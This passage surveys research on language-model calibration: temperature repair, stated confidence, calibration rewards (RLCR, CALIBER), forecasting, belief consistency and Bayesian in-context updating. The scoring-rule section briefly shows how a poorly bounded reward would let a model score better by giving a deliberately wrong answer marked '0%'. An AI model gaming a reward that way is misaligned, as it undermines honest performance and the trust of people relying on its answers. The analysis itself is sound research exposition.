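The usual way to fit a temperature is to choose the T that minimises log loss on questions with known answers. If there are no known answers, the base model can serve as a reference. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) chooses the single temperature that minimises the KL divergence between the post-trained model's distributions over the answer options and the base model's.

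This goes wrong when the two models prefer different answers. Suppose the post-trained model gives option A 95% and option B 5%, while the base model gives them 40% and 60%. No temperature can bring A below 50%, so the closest match is an even split, which requires an infinite temperature. Enough such questions would make the fitted temperature far too high. An earlier method, DACA, leaves these questions out, but they are common. The median disagreement rate across models was 29% on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, and 47% on MathQA, a set of maths word problems.

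SupportCal keeps these questions but gives them less weight. It divides the base model's probability for the post-trained model's answer by the base model's probability for its own most probable answer. In the example, this ratio is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. SupportCal then multiplies it by the average of the same ratio in a few other base models. If that average is 0.6, the question gets a weight of 0.4, compared with 1 for a question on which the two models give the same answer. The table gives the average ECE on top answers, in points.

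| Method | MedMCQA (12 models) | MathQA (7 models) |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 31.9 | 26.4 |
| Averaging over different orders of the options | 18.0 | 7.5 |
| DACA | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| SupportCal | 5.1 | 5.7 |

A single temperature per model thus removes around four-fifths of the calibration error without changing any answers, because a temperature can't change the ranking of the options within a question. This suggests that post-training mostly distorted the scale of the probabilities, as in model C, and left the ranking of the answers usable.

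A low ECE doesn't prove that the confidences still separate easy questions from hard ones. If a model gave every answer 95% confidence and got 60% right, a suitable temperature would bring every two-option confidence to 60% and the ECE to 0, but the confidences would be as uninformative as model A's. Showing that more information survived would also require AUROC or a proper scoring rule. There is also some contrary evidence. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked post-trained models to judge given answers, the confidences for right and wrong answers generally overlapped a great deal.

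### Where a temperature fails

A temperature fitted on one kind of question may not suit another. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four post-trained models on multiple-choice questions, with temperatures fitted either on general instructions or on questions like those in the test. The table gives ECE in points.

| Model | No repair | Fitted on general instructions | Fitted on similar questions |
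|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tülu 8B | 17.8 | 25.1 | 2.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 5.8 | 9.5 | 2.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11.2 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 33.5 | 27.4 | 5.6 |

The temperature from general instructions made calibration worse for two of the four models. Jin and colleagues propose changing the weights instead, through further training that rewards spread-out distributions while preserving performance on the training task. On the unfamiliar questions, this lowered Mistral's ECE to 8.2 points, but its accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%.

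A single temperature also can't correct both overconfidence and underconfidence. Suppose a model's two-option answers are right 80% of the time when its confidence is 95%, and 75% of the time when its confidence is 60%. Correcting the first group takes a temperature of about 2.1, and correcting the second takes about 0.37. Any temperature that improves one group's calibration makes the other's worse.

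Luo and colleagues' results were much weaker on judging the sentiment of tweets, a task outside question answering, with an average ECE of about 15 points after repair. Their method needs a fixed list of possible answers and access to the base model, which users of most commercial models don't have. It has no obvious equivalent for free text. Raising the temperature at every token changes what the model writes and, as janus found, can make the text incoherent.

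### Were the probabilities ever beliefs?

One could object that this is the wrong way to interpret a post-trained model's probabilities, because they describe a policy for choosing responses. According to Wagner and Abend's account of response prediction, a mismatch between such probabilities and accuracy is not necessarily a fault.

The objection is largely right for someone who reads a chatbot's reply and never sees the token probabilities. High token probabilities also don't show that a model is deceiving anyone or that it lacks usable information about its own errors. The success of temperature repair is some evidence that the model still has such information.

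Even if the objection is right, miscalibration is still a problem for a program that uses the probabilities as chances of being right. Suppose a clinic's software accepts answers above 90% and sends the rest to a doctor. If 100 answers arrive with a confidence of 95%, the clinic would expect 5 errors. With the model from the first example it gets 20, whatever the developers meant the numbers to be. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list similar uses in research, such as selecting training data by confidence, and in agents, where confidence may determine whether the program acts or asks the user. In these cases the operator has to measure calibration on the specific task and correct it if necessary. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) warns, however, that better calibration may lead users to trust wrong answers.

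The objection also does not cover every kind of overconfidence. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about the four options separately, presenting each as the assistant's answer, the confidences added up to at least 198% on average with every method they tried. A policy of always giving the best response would not explain such a total. Only one option can be correct, so at most one can be more likely right than wrong. A model that consistently followed the policy would therefore answer "true" for at most one option, and its total could not exceed 100%.

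## Confidence stated in words

A model that always gives the same answer can still convey uncertainty by writing a probability, such as "heads, 70%" for the biased coin. The model generates the "70" as text, so it may differ from the token probability of "heads". Measuring the calibration of the token probabilities therefore doesn't show how well calibrated the written probabilities are.

### An early result in favour of asking

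Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested five post-trained models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2, on trivia, school science and TruthfulQA. They compared two measures of confidence, the probability a model gave with its answer and the share of 10 sampled answers that agreed with the most common one. They used sampling because many of the models didn't expose token probabilities. The table gives GPT-4's calibration error.

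| Source of the confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among 10 samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| One guess with a probability | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Four guesses with probabilities | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

Asking for four guesses helped most on the two harder sets. People similarly become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. There were exceptions to the overall result, as Claude 1 did worse on SciQ when it stated one guess with a probability than when the researchers sampled its answers. The narrowing of outputs may also explain part of the overall gap between stated and sampled confidence, since a model that gives the same wrong answer 10 times out of 10 gets a sampled confidence of 100%.

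Later work on open models complicates the comparison, because an answer's token probability depends on the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, asked five post-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters for an answer and a probability. They then computed the token probability of that same answer after different prompts. It averaged 15% after the bare question and 73% after the prompt that had produced the answer. Chatbots probably tend to answer a bare question with a full sentence, which makes a one-word reply unlikely however sure the model is of the fact.

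Averaged over 20 combinations of model and dataset, stated confidence had an ECE of 43 points, while token probabilities had about 31, whether read after the bare question or the original prompt. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did after the bare question (AUROC 0.70 against 0.57), but worse than they did after the original prompt (0.76). So for small open models, asking for confidence isn't reliably better than reading token probabilities, and which method separates answers better can depend on the prompt used for the token probabilities.

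### Stated confidence in recent commercial models

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 commercial models 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some were puzzles or calculations, some asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and some were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. A model that guesses at random among four options and always writes "25%" gets a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875, and lower is better.

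Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a recent but small model, scored 0.367. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with little reasoning and about 0.12 with more. The best models were underconfident on the unknowable questions, where they stated 25% confidence but guessed right more often than that.

One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. ffrench-Constant and colleagues take this as a sign that the best models can match or exceed people at calibration. But the Brier score also rewards accuracy, and the volunteer was right only 70.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Stating 70.5% confidence in every answer would have given the volunteer a score of 0.208, and stating 82.7% would have given Gemini 0.143. The volunteer's actual score was about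 half that baseline, while Gemini's was little more than a quarter below its own, so the volunteer seems to have been better at telling which answers to trust.

Results also vary with the task. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of models that answer questions by searching through documents, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated 90% to 100% confidence in nearly all its answers. In the easier condition, its stated confidence averaged 98.5% across 123 such answers, and 83% of them were correct. Anthropic's Fable 5 stated a wider range of confidence levels.

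Such figures come from outside researchers, since developers seldom publish any calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that written confidence should be evaluated separately, because users and the programs that act on a model's output usually receive only the text.

### Why a squared-error penalty teaches honest numbers

Ordinary RLVR does not reward a model for stating an accurate probability. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whether the model states 60% or 100% confidence. A trainer can change this by subtracting a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

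Let p be the chance that an answer is right and q the number the model writes. With probability p the error is (1 − q)², and otherwise it is q², so the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the penalty is lowest at q = p, which makes squared error a proper scoring rule.

The penalty alone would teach the wrong lesson about answers, however. A model can avoid it entirely by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and writing "0%". Adding a reward of 1 for a correct answer gives an expected total of

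p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

When q = p, the total is p², which rises with p. The model therefore gets the highest total by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right. In the table, that probability is 60%.

| What the model does | Reward for correctness | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest answer, writes "100%" | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
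| Likeliest answer, writes "60%" | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| An answer with a 30% chance, writes "30%" | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| A deliberate mistake, writes "0%" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) prove this result in *Beyond Binary Rewards* and show that it extends to other bounded proper scoring rules. Log loss is unbounded. With log loss as the penalty, the honest 60% answer would score 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, which is worse than the deliberate mistake. The reward for correctness also has to be large enough. With the Brier penalty and a reward of only 0.5 for a right answer, an honest 30% answer would score −0.06, again worse than the deliberate mistake.

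The best policy under this reward can be deterministic, giving one answer and one confidence number for each question, with all the uncertainty expressed in the number. The reward has no term for staying close to the base model, so it doesn't make training a Bayesian update in the sense of the tilted distribution.

### Training with the combined reward

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. They started from Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, and had it write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and then its confidence. They trained one version on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They tested the model on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

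| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE (points) | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| RLVR plus a second network that rates its answers | 63.0% | 7 | 53.9% | 24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

On HotpotQA, RLVR's calibration error was 37%, exactly its share of wrong answers, and its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. A model that wrote "100%" every time would get the same two figures. The drop in error from 53 to 37 points therefore came from more accurate answers rather than more informative confidence statements. On the other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, RLVR made calibration worse.

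RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on familiar questions, but much of this came from matching the model's average confidence to its overall accuracy. A model that is right 62.1% of the time and always states 62.1% confidence has a Brier score of 0.235 (lower is better). The RLCR model scored 0.21, with an AUROC of 0.69, so its stated confidence distinguishes questions it can answer from those it can't, though far from perfectly.

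A second version, trained on maths, had an error of 10 points on maths problems, compared with 26 for RLVR, at nearly the same accuracy. A short round of SFT on written uncertainty analyses lowered the error to 8 points, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

The reward mattered more than the instruction to think about uncertainty. Giving the RLVR model the same analysis prompt on HotpotQA reduced its error only from 37 to 34 points. Removing the analysis from the RLCR model raised its error from 3 to 9.

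### Confidence before and after reasoning

A reasoning model can state its confidence before it starts on a problem or after it has an answer, and the correct confidence may differ between the two. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10 of 16 attempts, so its chance of success before any attempt is 62.5%. Half of the attempts produce reasoning that checks out, and their answers are right 95% of the time. The other half produce muddled reasoning, and their answers are right 30% of the time. After an attempt, the correct confidence is therefore 95% or 30%, depending on the reasoning. These average to 62.5%, as the rules of probability require.

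Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, train a model to write both numbers. The target for the first is the share of correct answers among all attempts at the same problem. The target for the second is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The total reward is the sum of the two calibration terms, the usual reward for a correct answer, and a reward for following the format.

The researchers began by training the first number alone, for 400 of the 500 steps in a 7-billion-parameter model and for 100 steps in a 30-billion-parameter one. They needed this warm-up because GRPO learns only from differences in reward between attempts at the same problem, and the target for the first number is the same in every attempt. If the model writes similar first numbers each time, the rewards for them hardly differ, and differences in the other rewards outweigh that small signal.

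Both models were trained on 30,000 maths problems with numerical answers (BigMathDigits). The table gives the ECE, in percentage points, of the confidence each model states as a number after reasoning. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and SimpleQA contains obscure factual questions.

| Test | RLVR, 7B | RLCR, 7B | CALIBER, 7B | RLVR, 30B | RLCR, 30B | CALIBER, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
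| BigMathDigits | 21.1 | 9.2 | 2.8 | 16.2 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| GPQA | 60.9 | 14.9 | 9.3 | 40.0 | 13.0 | 2.5 |
| TriviaQA | 31.7 | 16.1 | 8.2 | 41.8 | 14.4 | 11.1 |
| SimpleQA | 78.9 | 54.6 | 29.6 | 94.2 | 43.7 | 39.9 |

Accuracy on BigMathDigits was 78.0% for the smaller model and 81.7% for the larger, compared with 78.9% and 83.3% after RLVR. The maths figures probably overstate every method's performance slightly, because the researchers used the same test to choose which saved version of each model to report. On SimpleQA, the models were right only about 5% of the time, and they remained badly overconfident even with CALIBER.

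One rival method, which asked the 30B model for a confidence number only before reasoning, reached an ECE of 2.3 points on BigMathDigits, but its AUROC was 0.51, compared with 0.80 for CALIBER. Under the rival method, the model had apparently learned to write roughly the same number for every problem.

Finlay and colleagues also trained models with the two targets swapped. The 30B model's ECE rose from 2.5 to 14.3 points on GPQA and from 11.1 to 25.6 on TriviaQA, although the 7B model did slightly better on BigMathDigits with the swap. They conclude that each number needs its own target. The derivation above suggests that this is strictly necessary only for the number written after reasoning. A number written before reasoning has its lowest expected squared error at the success rate even if its target is the outcome of a single attempt, though that target is noisier. But a number written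 after reasoning loses information if its target is the average over all attempts, because the clean solution and the muddled one in the example would both get 62.5%.

CALIBER's second confidence score changed modestly in response to the reasoning. On unfamiliar questions, the 7B model raised its confidence by an average of 5.0 points when its answer was right and lowered it by an average of 3.6 when it was wrong.

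### Forecasts of real events

The same penalty can train a model to forecast events. The trainer takes questions that have since resolved, such as whether a bill passed by a certain date, and penalises the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. No extra reward for correctness is needed, because the question fixes the event, so the model can't switch to one that is easier to predict.

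But a single outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 90% gets a penalty of 0.01 when the event happens and 0.81 when it doesn't. A forecast of 70% gets 0.09 or 0.49. The overconfident forecast scores better seven times out of ten, but its average penalty is 0.25, compared with 0.21 for the accurate one. A trainer therefore needs many fairly independent questions, since one election result can settle dozens of related ones at once.

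A good score on old questions may also reflect memory, if the outcomes were in the model's pretraining text. Live benchmarks avoid this by asking about events that haven't happened yet, but they take a long time to yield enough results. Even after 100 independent events forecast at 70% have resolved, the observed frequency can be 9 points off by chance.

Consistency is easier to check because it doesn't require waiting for the outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a bill will pass and a 55% chance that it won't, and will bet at those prices. Someone can sell the forecaster both bets for 1.15, pay out 1 whatever happens, and keep the difference. An inconsistency like this shows that at least one of the probabilities is wrong, although consistent probabilities can be wrong too. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) reports that Paleka and colleagues have used such guaranteed profits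 to score language models that make forecasts.

### Do the numbers behave like beliefs?

Some philosophers hold that a system has beliefs if one can predict its actions well by assuming that it has them and acts rationally. Smolin and Wilder (2026) use this view as a working test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They check whether a stated confidence of 70% fits with everything else the model does, without settling whether the model has an inner life.

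A model's stated confidence can be compared with how often it gives the same answer when resampled. The two match if, for example, an answer given with 70% confidence appears in about 70% of samples. The match is usually loose. Across 30 models and 10 tasks, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) finds only weak agreement between stated confidence and internal signals for individual answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) compares how firmly models word their claims with how often repeated samples contradict them. The best models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, where 1 is perfect and a model that never hedges would get about 0.5.

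*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that when models judge whether a text is faithful to its source, their stated confidence agrees better with their verdicts in newer GPT, Claude and Gemini models than in GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Stated confidence can differ from an answer's share of the samples without being wrong, because the most common answer to a maths problem can be right far more often than its share suggests. Agreement across all samples also doesn't mean the model will keep its answer when the prompt changes. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) tested a Qwen3 model on 995 questions it had answered correctly in all 30 samples. Adding interfering context to the prompt reduced accuracy to 33.8%.

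Stated confidence also seems to depend on more than token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that a Gemma model's internal activity just after its answer explained a further 38% of the variation in stated confidence, beyond what the answer's token probabilities explained.

A second test is to reword the question. Potash asked seven models from 2026 the same questions in three wordings and measured how far the results moved in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. The typical variation was 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.34 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.64 for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. Confidence also depends on how the answer is written. When Kim and Kang gave their models two accepted names for the same correct answer, confidence was 11 points higher for the more standard name. It was only about 6 points higher for a correct answer than for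 a plausible wrong one.

The probabilities of an event and its negation should sum to 1. The probabilities given by Potash's models almost always did, even though each question was asked in a separate conversation, so the model could not simply subtract its first answer from 1. When there are several competing answers, the probabilities sum to 1 less reliably. Damani and colleagues found that RLCR's confidences in different answers to the same question summed to about 1 on HotpotQA, but to more than 1 on unfamiliar datasets. RLVR's totals were further from 1.

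Potash's main test is harder. Suppose a news source may be careful or careless, and a model has to judge from its record whether its latest report is true. If the model says that the source is careful with probability 80%, and that the report is true with probability 80% if so and 50% if not, it has committed itself to

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74

When someone asks directly whether the report is true, the model should therefore say 74%. LawZero, a non-profit research organisation, plans to train a predictor to be consistent in this way. Potash tested whether ordinary models already are.

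On average, the direct answer differed from the implied one by 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. All seven models were nearly consistent on the simpler problems when the prompt gave every number. The gaps grew when models had to turn phrases such as "most sources are careful" into numbers and combine several claims. Some of the inconsistency was noise. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large gaps on average, but GLM's mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, while many of Gemini's stayed in the same direction. Averaging over several wordings would reduce GLM's gaps but wouldn't remove Gemini's.

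In all seven models, larger gaps between the two estimates went with larger errors, so a user can find doubtful answers without knowing the correct ones. Part of this link is automatic, because two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the correct value.

Smolin and Wilder tested whether models make decisions consistent with the probabilities they state. They gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: patients who might need a kidney test, games in which one player is secretly a werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. They asked 16 questions about each case. Some asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision, with the stakes described in different ways. For example, telling a model to act above a probability of one-third is equivalent to telling it that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm.

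They then tried to explain all 16 responses to a case with a single hidden number z between 0 and 1. In their statistical model, the stated probability varies around z, and the log-odds of choosing an action rise linearly with the log-odds of z. For the most capable language models, z inferred from some responses explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the others. Adding a second hidden number per case gave no detectable improvement. The predictions also held for settings and descriptions of the stakes that weren't used to fit the statistical model. Weaker language models were much less predictable.

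By this standard, the numbers that capable models write are reasonable measurements of something that works like a belief, at least for yes-or-no questions. The test does not measure accuracy, because a model could be consistently wrong about every patient and still pass. Smolin and Wilder also split single runs into several branches after some initial reasoning and queried each branch. The inferred beliefs changed appreciably as the reasoning continued, so a stated probability may describe one run better than it describes the model's weights.

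## Updating on evidence in the prompt

Bayes' rule specifies how much a model's probabilities should change when new evidence arrives. They can change by the wrong amount even if they are consistent with one another. Here the evidence is text in the prompt and the weights stay fixed, unlike in the Bayesian account of training, where the reward was the evidence and the weights changed.

### Forecasting the next flip

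Take a coin with an unknown chance of heads, θ, and the same flat prior as in the iterated-learning example. If ten flips give 7 heads, the posterior is proportional to θ⁷(1 − θ)³. To forecast the next flip, one averages θ over the posterior:

p(next flip is heads) = (7 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 8/12

This is the posterior predictive, the probability of the next observation averaged over all hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probability. It is a little below the observed 70% because the flat prior has the same effect as adding one head and one tail to the data.

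After one more flip, the forecast will be 9/13 if the coin lands heads and 8/13 if it lands tails. Its expected value is

(8/12) × (9/13) + (4/12) × (8/13) = 8/12

The forecast will change with new flips, but the Bayesian expects the change to be zero on average. If the Bayesian expected the forecast to rise, it should have been higher already. Statisticians call this the martingale property. It also means that, given only the first ten flips, the probability of heads is 8/12 for the 11th flip, the 12th and the 100th.

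### What conditioning guarantees

A language model defines a probability for every sequence of tokens, and its next-token probabilities are conditional probabilities under that distribution. They therefore satisfy the rules of conditioning by construction, however bad the predictions are. For example, a model that always gives heads a probability of 99% after a tail and 1% after a head satisfies these rules, even though it learns nothing about the coin from the flips.

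To be Bayesian in a more useful sense, a model has to predict as if each observation were evidence about a hidden cause of the data, such as a coin's bias. It should also ignore the order of the data when the order carries no information. Seven heads followed by three tails provide the same evidence about a coin's bias as any other arrangement of those ten flips.

A sequence is exchangeable if every reordering of it is equally probable. Under mild conditions, a forecaster that treats the data as exchangeable makes the same predictions as a Bayesian with some prior over a hidden cause. This follows from a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, as *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) explains. Researchers can therefore look for Bayesian behaviour without knowing what happens inside the network.

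### The case for implicit inference

In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. Xie and colleagues (2021) argue in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that this ability follows from pretraining. Each document has a hidden theme that shapes all of its text, so a good predictor has to infer the theme from the words so far. A prompt with several solved examples looks like a document whose theme is the task, so the model can infer the task in the same way.

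Suppose the prompt is a list of countries, each paired with a city, and the model initially assigns equal probability to two themes, capitals and largest cities. The list contains "Australia: Canberra". If a list of capitals would pair Australia with Canberra 95% of the time, and a list of largest cities would mistakenly do so 1% of the time, the probability that the list is of capitals rises to 99%. After "Turkey:", the model should then predict Ankara rather than Istanbul.

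Xie and colleagues prove a version of this for artificial text from hidden Markov models, simple processes in which an unseen state determines each word. The proof assumes a perfectly trained model, as Falck and colleagues point out, so real models may behave differently.

### Where the martingale property failed

Falck and colleagues give the example of a company that has drug trial results for 50 of 100 patients and asks a language model to fill in the rest. If the model's predictions drift as it generates more results, it is adding information that nobody has observed, and its answer may depend on which patient it fills in first.

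The experiments tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The prompt described the observations as independent draws from one source and then listed them. Each model continued the list, up to 200 times per setting. One check compared the average of the first half of the generated values with that of the second half. Another checked whether a value was as closely related to later values as to the one right after it. A model failed if its result fell outside the range that a Bayesian reference model produced by chance.

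| Data in the prompt | Length of the continuation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 coin flips | 25 flips | Most models passed, GPT-4 failed on two of three coins |
| 50 coin flips | 100 flips | Failures were more frequent |
| 100 numbers from a bell curve with mean −1 | 50 numbers | All models except GPT-3.5 failed |
| Patients with or without fever and a disease | Half as many patients | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models tested, both deviated |

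In a longer run, Llama 2 and Mistral were given 100 coin flips and generated 1,000 more, and their output drifted steadily towards one side. GPT-3.5 passed the checks on the bell curve, but the numbers it generated had a variance of 0.71. The prompt gave the true variance as 1, and a Bayesian predictor that is also uncertain about the mean has to predict a variance above 1.

A third check tested whether uncertainty shrank as data accumulated. For a Bayesian, quadrupling the number of flips roughly halves the spread of plausible values for the coin's bias. The spread implied by Llama 2's and GPT-3.5's continuations shrank more slowly. The large GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate.

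### Does failing the test rule out Bayes' rule?

The test rules out updating that ignores order, but not every prior. For example, a Bayesian who is certain that a coin alternates will, after a head, forecast tails for the next flip and heads for the one after. The two forecasts differ, so the martingale property fails even though every step follows Bayes' rule.

The prompts specified that the flips were independent, so a model that predicted on that basis should have passed. But a model of text could reasonably assign some probability to this being false, because people who make up "random" flips tend to alternate too often. Falck and colleagues consider a different Bayesian explanation for the failure, a strong prior about the coin's bias, and find that it doesn't fit GPT-3.5. With few flips, the model's spread was so narrow that the prior would have to be concentrated near the true bias.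 With many flips, its spread was wider than such a prior allows. This makes a strong prior about the coin's bias unlikely but doesn't rule out more complicated priors about who typed the flips.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian prediction, and ask how much these effects worsen forecasts. Suppose the correct forecast is 66.7%, and a model forecasts 60% when the coin flips come in one order and 73.3% when they come in another. Despite this gap, the model's average log loss is 0.647 nats, only slightly above the correct forecast's 0.637, and averaging the two forecasts removes the extra loss entirely. Chlon and colleagues prove that the extra loss always equals the loss from error in the order-averaged forecast plus the loss added by using a single order.

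With 256 coin flips in the prompt, the extra loss was 0.020 bits per flip for the post-trained Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and 0.011 for the one with 14 billion. Both figures are for forecasts mixed with 1% of a uniform distribution to rule out extreme values.

Short sequences are a better test, because after 256 flips almost any sensible way of counting gives nearly the same forecast. After four heads in a row, the observed proportion of heads is 100%, but a Bayesian with a flat prior would give the next flip an 83% chance of heads. With four flips in the prompt, the smaller Qwen model's forecasts were 0.011 bits from those of a Bayesian with a similar prior and about 0.145 bits from the observed proportions. This is good evidence that the model doesn't simply report frequencies. But these figures use forecasts averaged over many orderings of the flips, which removes the order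 effects that Falck and colleagues object to.

The loss from depending on the order of evidence isn't always small, either. When Chlon and colleagues gave models several pieces of evidence for a factual question, averaging predictions over different orders of the evidence reduced the loss by 0.104 nats per token for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Some of the order sensitivity comes from how the network represents position, which a language model needs to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". When Chlon and colleagues trained small networks on coin flips without any position signal, the order effects disappeared. In a base Qwen model, restarting the position count within each example cut the variation between orders by a factor of about 21 but made predictions slightly worse.

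The two papers also measure different things. Chlon and colleagues score forecasts of data that someone else supplied, while Falck and colleagues have the model predict from its own earlier output. An error of a fraction of a percentage point hardly matters for one forecast but can build up over a thousand generated flips. A user who wants only the next prediction can often tolerate that error, but the drug company in the example can't safely do so.

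### Forgetting old flips

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, studied how models weigh each coin flip in a prompt. Given 50 wordings of prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", every model favoured heads. Telling a base model how biased the coin was had little effect, and it generally still gave heads a probability of 60% to 80%. Showing it flips worked much better. Three flips brought Llama 3.1 8B noticeably closer to the right probability, although it still hadn't reached it after 100.

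The researchers then changed the coin halfway through a sequence of 100 flips, from a 75% to a 25% chance of heads, and fitted a rule in which old flips gradually lose weight. Each new flip multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by γ. If γ is 1, every flip counts equally, as in the ordinary Bayesian calculation. Once the sequence is long, the rule becomes

new forecast = γ × old forecast + (1 − γ) × latest flip

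where heads counts as 1 and tails as 0. A γ below 1 fitted better, in some cases almost perfectly. The best values ranged from 0.31 for the post-trained Gemma 2 2B to 0.91 for the post-trained Mistral 7B.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that models broadly follow Bayesian updates and that most errors come from bad priors, but this is too generous to some of the models. OLMoE, a base model, had a γ of 0.33, so all the flips it has seen together carry only about one and a half times the weight of the latest one, and evidence hardly accumulates. Forgetting old flips helps when the coin's bias changes, and a Bayesian who thought it might change would forget them too. At the end of the test sequence, the true chance of heads was 25%, but a reasoner who counted all 100 flips equally would expect about 50%.

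A forgetful forecaster can pass the martingale checks. If γ is 0.9 and the current forecast is 66.7%, a head raises it to 70% and a tail lowers it to 60%, so the expected value of the next forecast is still 66.7%. But the forecast depends heavily on the order of the flips. Starting from 50%, ten heads followed by ten tails lead to a forecast of 29%, while the reverse order leads to 71%. The forecaster also never becomes sure of anything, because the latest flip always has a weight of 10%. Falck and colleagues' third check, on whether uncertainty shrinks, is therefore an important addition to the other two.

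### Updates about people and books

Coins are a narrow test. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, used ordinary sentences on ten subjects. In one example, the text says "I prefer reading social observers" and continues with "My favourite author is", followed by either Jane Austen or William Shakespeare. The researchers measured how much the first sentence changed the odds between the two names. They also reversed the sentences, to see how much more probable the model found "social observers" after Austen than after Shakespeare. By Bayes' rule, the two should match:

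change in log odds = ln( p(evidence | Austen) / p(evidence | Shakespeare) )

If the phrase is four times as likely after Austen, the odds in her favour should quadruple. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two sides of this equation over 6,460 combinations of names, evidence and earlier conversation. The two sides come from texts with the sentences in opposite orders, so the rules of conditioning don't guarantee a high score, and the coefficient is another test of whether order matters.

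A correlation does not measure the size of the updates. A model whose log-odds updates were always half the correct size would still have a correlation of 1. Imran and colleagues therefore also report a gradient, the average size of the actual update relative to the expected one. The table compares small and large models in five families.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Gradient |
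|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 and 1.6 | 0.48 and 0.60 | 0.35 and 0.33 |
| Pythia | 0.2 and 12 | 0.51 and 0.68 | 0.34 and 0.40 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 and 10 | 0.59 and 0.69 | 0.30 and 0.35 |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 and 8 | 0.66 and 0.74 | 0.38 and 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 and 15 | 0.67 and 0.74 | 0.39 and 0.48 |

Larger models did better on the coefficient, but all of them updated too little. With a gradient of 0.48, evidence that should multiply the odds by ten multiplies them by only about three. Imran and colleagues don't know why the models update too little, but they suspect it has to do with the evidence phrases being much less probable than the names.

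*Are language models rational?* (2024) raises the more basic objection that a model's probabilities apply to text and don't measure how strongly it believes a proposition. That seems right for this test, because the model has no favourite author and its probabilities concern what some writer will say next. A high coefficient still shows that the model draws consistent conclusions about the writer, the kind of inference Xie and colleagues describe. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) extends the coefficient to games, using beliefs the model writes out and beliefs a simple classifier reads from its internal activity.

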